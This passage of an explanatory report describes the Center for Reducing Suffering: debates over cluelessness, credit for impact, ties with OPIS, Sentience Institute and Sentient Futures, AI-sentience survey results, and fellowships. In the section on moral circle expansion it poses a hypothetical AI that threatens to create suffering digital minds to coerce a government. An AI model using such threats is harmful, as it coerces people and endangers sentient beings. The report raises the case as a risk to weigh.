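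Clifton moved part-time to Polaris Ventures, a funder, to lead its animal welfare grantmaking. He thought his values were more likely to favour this work, but he wasn't confident that it escaped the problem. His successors, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, took the arguments seriously but still thought CLR should continue. In the announcement, they did not try to refute the arguments, and they acknowledged that the low probability of s-risks makes it harder to find reliable ways to prevent them, presumably because a small side effect can outweigh a tiny reduction in risk. Taylor left the staff that August, and Cook stayed on as managing director. Clifton and Taylor are now trustees.

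CLR has since done some research on when an intervention is robust enough to use, including ways that its work on personas and safe Pareto improvements could backfire. DiGiovanni still leads the safe Pareto improvements agenda despite his doubts.

DiGiovanni's earlier introduction to s-risks describes two possible ways around cluelessness. One is to look for events that could lock in a bad state of the world for a very long time, such as the creation of an extremely powerful AI with fixed goals. People would then need to predict effects only up to that event, though they would still have to know which lasting states are worse. The other is to put future people, who will know more, in a better position to prevent s-risks. CRS relies heavily on this second idea, and describes its goal as building capacity over long periods so that future suffering reducers can do better. But its founders would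 still have to show that a larger movement is more likely to help than harm.

Vinding wrote two essays on the problem in 2025. He doubted that people are completely clueless, but asked what would follow if they were. In the first, he imagined someone with 95% credence in a moral view that counts all consequences and 5% in a view that counts only the consequences people can realistically assess. If people are completely clueless, the first view gives no advice, so the person can follow the second. In one of his simple models, 99% of the value that people can influence falls within the next 700 years. In another, which allows for expansion into space, almost all of it falls within 10,000 years.

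The argument works only if the first view provides no guidance at all. If it gave even a weak reason to do something else, its 95% weight could make that reason decisive. The argument is also in some tension with CRS's principle that suffering matters equally whenever it happens. Vinding can reply that distant suffering is just as bad but that we are less responsible for what we cannot foresee. Even so, a shorter horizon would leave out some of the largest s-risks, which could unfold over millions of years.

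Vinding's follow-up, *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, does not depend on consequences in the same way. He imagines a general who can stop soldiers from torturing people but has no idea of the long-term effects, and argues that a compassionate person would stop the torture anyway. He adds that saving 1,000 chickens from being boiled alive is more virtuous than saving ten, so this approach can still favour doing more good with the same resources.

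These are good reasons to keep reducing suffering, but they are weaker reasons to work on s-risks. One of Vinding's examples is a donor who picks a charity with a strong record of preventing suffering. No s-risk group has a record like that, because the disasters it wants to prevent may be centuries away. Someone who accepted both cluelessness and Vinding's reply might well fund animal welfare, as Clifton did.

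### Advice to donors and the problem of credit

In 2020, Baumann recommended that donors support both CLR and CRS, saying that both were doing crucial research. He also thought extra money was likely to matter more for s-risks than for other longtermist work, because Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism, did not focus on s-risks. For donors who wanted something less abstract, he suggested Animal Ethics, the Good Food Institute or Wild Animal Initiative. He disclosed his interest in recommending his own organisation.

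Another user asked what great success for CRS would look like after ten years. Baumann hoped that many more thoughtful people would care about s-risks and that research on them would have spread into universities or other social movements. The user pointed out that CLR or someone else could cause this, so it would be weak evidence that CRS had made a difference. They thought other longtermist groups had the same problem, probably more so because there were more of them, and suggested that CRS run a small survey on the quality and impact of its work. Baumann had already said that CRS had no procedures for measuring its impact, and he did not respond to the suggestion in the thread.

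The paper on malevolent actors illustrates the difficulty. CLR listed it among its own research for 2020, while CRS uses it in its strategic plan to show how others might take up CRS's ideas, though it notes that CRS can claim only part of the credit.

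## How is CRS connected with OPIS, Sentience Institute and the wider community?

CRS has few formal ties with groups other than CLR. Its closest recent partner is Sentient Futures, which works on AI and nonhuman minds and has also worked with two CRS staff members. Its links with the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering (OPIS) and Sentience Institute are mostly citations, an endorsement and some interviews. Several of these groups are historically closer to CLR because they or their founders were once involved with EAF.

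### OPIS and people in extreme pain

Jonathan Leighton, a biochemist by training, founded OPIS in Switzerland in 2016. It campaigns for people in severe pain to get drugs that governments restrict, mainly morphine for people dying of cancer and psychedelics for people with cluster headaches. In March 2018 it co-organised an expert panel on morphine at the UN Human Rights Council, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Jonathan Leighton*.

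A cluster headache is an excruciating pain around one eye. According to OPIS's *Cluster headaches*, attacks usually last from 15 minutes to three hours and can come as often as eight to ten times a day. About 0.1% of people have them at some point in their lives. Many patients report that LSD or psilocybin, the active substance in "magic mushrooms", stops their attacks. The clinical evidence is promising but limited. In one trial published in 2022, attacks fell by about 30% over three weeks, but there were too few participants for a statistically significant result. An extension of the trial found a statistically significant fall of 50%.

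OPIS worked with TheraPsil, a Canadian non-profit, on access to psilocybin, and in June 2024 Health Canada allowed a cluster headache patient to use it legally. In November 2026 OPIS sent four recommendations to a UN expert panel on drug policy. One was to let patients take these substances at home where medically appropriate.

OPIS's ethics are close to CRS's. OPIS calls its view "xNU+", where "NU" comes from negative utilitarianism, though OPIS keeps only parts of that theory. The "U" means trying to have the most impact, without adding happiness and suffering into one total. The "x" limits the priority to extreme suffering, which excludes pinpricks and ordinary headaches. The plus sign means that the view also considers people's need to live happy and meaningful lives. On this view, creating happiness elsewhere cannot cancel out intense suffering, and Vinding has defended similar views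 about extreme suffering.

The two groups differ mainly over whose suffering to work on. OPIS can identify particular patients and try to measure their suffering. It proposed a measure called "days lived with extreme suffering", which Parra-Hinojosa and colleagues used in 2025 to estimate that cluster headaches cause about 3 million such days a year. A 2024 estimate was about 5 million, so even this kind of suffering is hard to count. In 2024 OPIS also launched a global survey to measure suffering more widely. It hoped for 5,000 to 10,000 responses, according to *Survey to Measure Suffering*, a notice from the international hospice association IAHPC.

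CRS can't make a comparable estimate for s-risks, so its case depends on scale. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one possible future contains 10^18 days of extreme suffering and that CRS could reduce its probability by one in a billion. This would prevent a billion days in expectation, more than cluster headaches cause in 300 years. But because of cluelessness, nobody can be sure that CRS would make such a future less likely rather than more.

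OPIS has some interest in the longer term. Leighton published a post called "Promoting compassionate longtermism" in December 2022, and he writes in his EA Forum profile that OPIS is putting more of its effort into getting governments to prioritise preventing intense suffering. CRS has moved in a similar direction, recently arguing for working through institutions such as legal systems and markets because they have disproportionate power. There is no evidence that the two groups planned this together.

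The documented ties are limited. When Baumann answered questions on the EA Forum in 2020, Vinding joined in and listed seven authors who had defended the special importance of extreme suffering, including Leighton for his 2011 book *The Battle for Compassion*. Vinding has also endorsed Leighton's work, praising its "radical yet pragmatic path forward".

OPIS and CRS have no known joint programmes, shared staff or payments between them. OPIS does not list CRS among its partners on cluster headaches, but most of those are patient groups and drug policy organisations, so this isn't strong evidence. Leighton has an older connection with EAF. He sat on its advisory council from 2014 to 2016, when it was called GBS Switzerland and FRI was just getting started.

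### Sentience Institute and digital minds

Sentience Institute is a think tank that studies moral circle expansion, the widening of the set of beings whose interests people consider. It came out of Sentience Politics, a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) that combined research on animal advocacy with political campaigns. EAF split the project in 2017. Sentience Politics kept the campaigns, and two of its staff, Kelly Witwicki and Jacy Reese (now Jacy Reese Anthis), founded Sentience Institute to do the research. EAF's *Update on the future of Sentience Politics* announced a $60,000 seed grant for the new group, which Witwicki and Reese expected to cover all their costs until the end of the year. They planned to start with farmed animals, although their mission covered all sentient beings, whatever their species or physical make-up.

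Unlike CRS, Sentience Institute and CLR therefore both came out of EAF. Sentience Institute was still active in January 2026, when Pauketat (2026) reported in *2025 End of Year Summary* that it now focuses on digital minds, meaning digital systems that appear to have mental faculties such as reasoning and emotion. It was still collecting survey data on animals and food, and asking for donations to keep going.

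Its best-known project is a survey of what Americans think about AI and sentience. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) reported the first two waves, from 2021 and 2023, with 3,500 responses in total. They found surprisingly high moral concern for the welfare of AI systems.

The third wave took place in November and December 2024. The researchers put the same questions to 1,099 adults from a nationally representative sample and 1,510 from Prolific, a website where many academics recruit participants. They wanted to know whether Prolific was good enough for this kind of research. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) reported in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* that the two groups differed significantly on 82% of the questions.

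| Question | National sample | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Supports a ban on developing sentient AI | 66% | 57% |
| Believes that sentient AI already exists | 17% | 11% |
| Believes that sentient AI is possible | 35% | 41% |

People on Prolific had more experience with AI but showed less moral concern for it. Differences in age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI explained only about 4% of the gap in moral concern, so researchers can't easily correct for the gap. Advocates may therefore find that a message that works on Prolific fails with the public.

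Support for a ban on sentient AI in the national samples rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. People may want a ban because they fear sentient machines, so the rise isn't clear evidence of growing compassion. Either motive could help prevent s-risks by stopping the creation of minds that could suffer. But if companies build such minds anyway, voters who supported a ban out of fear may do little to protect them.

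Sentience Institute's ties with CRS are intellectual, and the two groups have no known staff, papers or funding in common. Baumann, Vinding and Tomasik all gave feedback on Anthis's essay *Why I prioritize moral circle expansion over reducing extinction risk through artificial intelligence alignment*. So did Clifton, Oesterheld and Max Daniel, who all worked at FRI at some point, so the feedback did not come only from CRS's circle. Sentience Institute also interviewed Baumann twice for its podcast. In the second interview, Sentience Institute (2021) asked him what longtermism means for animal advocacy and what people should do next for artificial minds.

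### Can a wider moral circle backfire?

The first interview was mostly about whether moral circle expansion is a good way to reduce s-risks. In Sentience Institute's *Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering on moral circle expansion* (2021), Baumann argued that values are fundamental because they determine what people do with their technology. He said that excluding some beings from moral concern usually leads to bad results, as with animals today. He thought animals and artificial minds were most at risk in future because they have no political power. People might come to care about humanoid robots but not about an algorithm running on a chip.

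He also liked that this approach doesn't depend on predicting one particular future. A society that cares about digital minds is less likely to mistreat them, whether they turn out to be workers, companions or research subjects. He thought improving politics had the same advantage.

Baumann has written about the question for both CLR and CRS. *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, published on CLR's blog, suggests that spreading good values could have a lasting influence on society or bring more people into a movement. *Longtermism and animal advocacy* (Baumann, 2020), which CRS published later, discusses whether longtermists should make expanding the moral circle a priority.

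He admitted in the interview that concern for animals might not last for centuries even if advocates won it now. He also said that advocacy can be close to a zero-sum game, in which everybody pushes their own values and not much changes overall. He answered that CRS tries to encourage moral reflection and develop its views, not just spread them.

The objection that moral circle expansion could backfire is more troubling. An AI that wants something from a government might threaten to create a million suffering digital minds. The threat could only work if the government cares about digital minds, so its compassion gives the AI a reason to make the threat, and perhaps to carry it out. In this respect, moral circle expansion is like a surrogate goal in reverse, since it could draw threats towards beings who can actually suffer.

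Baumann took this very seriously, although he called such risks somewhat exotic. He thought the answer depended partly on whether most expected suffering lies in the worst 1% of scenarios or is spread more widely. Suppose moral circle expansion reduces suffering by 10% in 99 of 100 equally likely futures and increases it by 10% in the other one. It then helps overall only if that one future contains less suffering than the other 99 combined. Baumann guessed that the truth was somewhere between the two. He concluded that people should look for ways to lower the risk, but that giving up on moral circle expansion would go too far.

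This conclusion is reasonable because indifference to digital minds could also lead to suffering on a huge scale. The remedy he suggested, keeping the animal movement from becoming toxic or extremely controversial, might stop people from hurting animals or digital minds out of spite towards activists. But it would do little about a calculated threat, which works whenever the target cares, however popular the cause is.

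CLR's introductory guide is more cautious about broad approaches in general. DiGiovanni argues that they could improve a wider range of futures but could also have many unintended effects. Targeted work, such as designing AI systems that are less prone to destructive conflict, may avoid some of these.

### Sentient Futures and the animal groups

Sentient Futures, formerly AI for Animals, runs conferences and an online community. Its *AI, Animals and Digital Minds NYC 2025* describes the group's mission as rapidly building up the community that tries to make AI and other transformative technologies go well for sentient nonhumans. CRS shares this aim, and Alistair Stewart wrote an article for CRS about animals in AI governance.

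Stewart is also the clearest link between the two groups. He helped organise the London conference AI, Animals, & Digital Minds in May and June 2025, and now works at CRS. About 115 people attended the first day, at University College London, and up to 60 came to a weekend of sessions that participants proposed. Sentient Futures put the total at almost 900 people, but this included more than 750 livestream views.

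One speaker, Adrià Moret, argued that some methods of making AI safe for humans, such as restricting its behaviour, could harm AI systems if they have welfare. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that companies might decide their AI isn't conscious whenever consciousness would be inconvenient. Leighton gave a talk on compassionate ethics in AI and governance. This was the nearest thing to a joint event between OPIS and people from CRS, although Sentient Futures ran it and Stewart may not have worked for CRS yet.

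The conference cost just under £27,000. The money came mainly from Sentient Futures, ticket sales and an unnamed donor, so there is no sign that CRS paid for it.

Zoé Roy-Stang, the other shared person, helped Sentient Futures design programmes before taking charge of CRS's fellowship. CRS says her job also includes collaborations with Sentient Futures. It doesn't describe them there, but this is still better evidence of a working relationship than there is for CRS and either OPIS or Sentience Institute.

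CRS's links with the main groups working on wild animals are weaker. Wild Animal Initiative researches how to understand and improve wild animals' lives. One of its two predecessors, Wild-Animal Suffering Research, began as an EAF project in 2016 and was part of Sentience Politics for about a year, according to the EA Forum's *Wild Animal Initiative*. EAF kept the project when it split Sentience Politics in 2017. The other predecessor was Utility Farm. Wild Animal Initiative (2019) explained that the two merged because their work and values overlapped so much.

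Animal Ethics is a charity that opposes discrimination based on species and draws attention to wild animal suffering. One of its founders, the philosopher Oscar Horta, spoke at the London conference about the future of wild animals. Both charities have received grants from CLR's fund, and Baumann recommended both to donors in 2020. CRS also writes about wild animals and shares some of their aims, but it has no known staff or programmes in common with either of them.

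### Courses, fellowships and a survey

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) ran an introductory fellowship on s-risks before CRS had one. In late 2023, CLR was already taking applications for its second.

| Start | Organiser | Programme |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | CLR | Second introductory fellowship |
| September 2024 | CRS | First s-risk fellowship |
| After November 2024 | CLR | Foundations Course |
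| Late January 2026 | CLR | Fundamentals Program |
| Early February 2026 | CRS | Second s-risk fellowship |
| July 2026 | CRS | Suffering-focused ethics course |

CRS designed its fellowship to complement CLR's, and when announcing it hoped that graduates would be better prepared to go on to CLR's fellowship. A forum user who asked how the new programme would be broader was told that CLR concentrated on specific sources of s-risk, such as conflict between AI systems, whereas CRS would cover more perspectives, types of risk and possible solutions. The six-week online curriculum also included careers, better decision-making in institutions, and how to stay motivated and mentally healthy while working on suffering.

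CLR kept running its own fellowship alongside CRS's, under new names and with a clearer focus on its own research. It soon began recommending CRS's fellowship to anyone interested in s-risks outside CLR's priority areas. It did so in *Announcing the CLR Foundations Course and CLR S-Risk Seminars* and again for 2026. Neither group describes the programmes as jointly run.

CRS had imagined people taking its fellowship first and then the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) programme, but the dates overlapped in 2026. CLR planned its programme for late January to the start of March, with about five hours of work a week, and CRS started its six-week fellowship in early February. Anyone who wanted to take them in that order would have had to wait for CLR's next round.

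CRS added a course on suffering-focused ethics in 2026. According to Roy-Stang, it was to run online from 13 July to 23 August. The third week's topic was whether such views are implausible or "just unfashionable". CRS thinks that academic philosophers often dismiss negative utilitarianism too quickly, so the course is a way for CRS to argue for its values as well as to recruit people. There is no known public data on how many people took the course or either of CRS's fellowships, or on what they did afterwards.

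CRS also ran a community survey, which closed on 15 February 2026. In *Help Shape the Future of CRS Programming (5-minute Suffering Reduction Community Survey)*, it asked people which programmes they would join, what might stop them and whether they wanted to lead anything. No results are publicly known. CRS extended the deadlines for the survey, the 2026 fellowship and the ethics course. This may mean that responses were slow, but organisers often extend deadlines for other reasons.

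The survey was about what CRS should offer next. In 2020, a forum user had suggested asking about the impact of CRS's past work, but the survey did not cover that.
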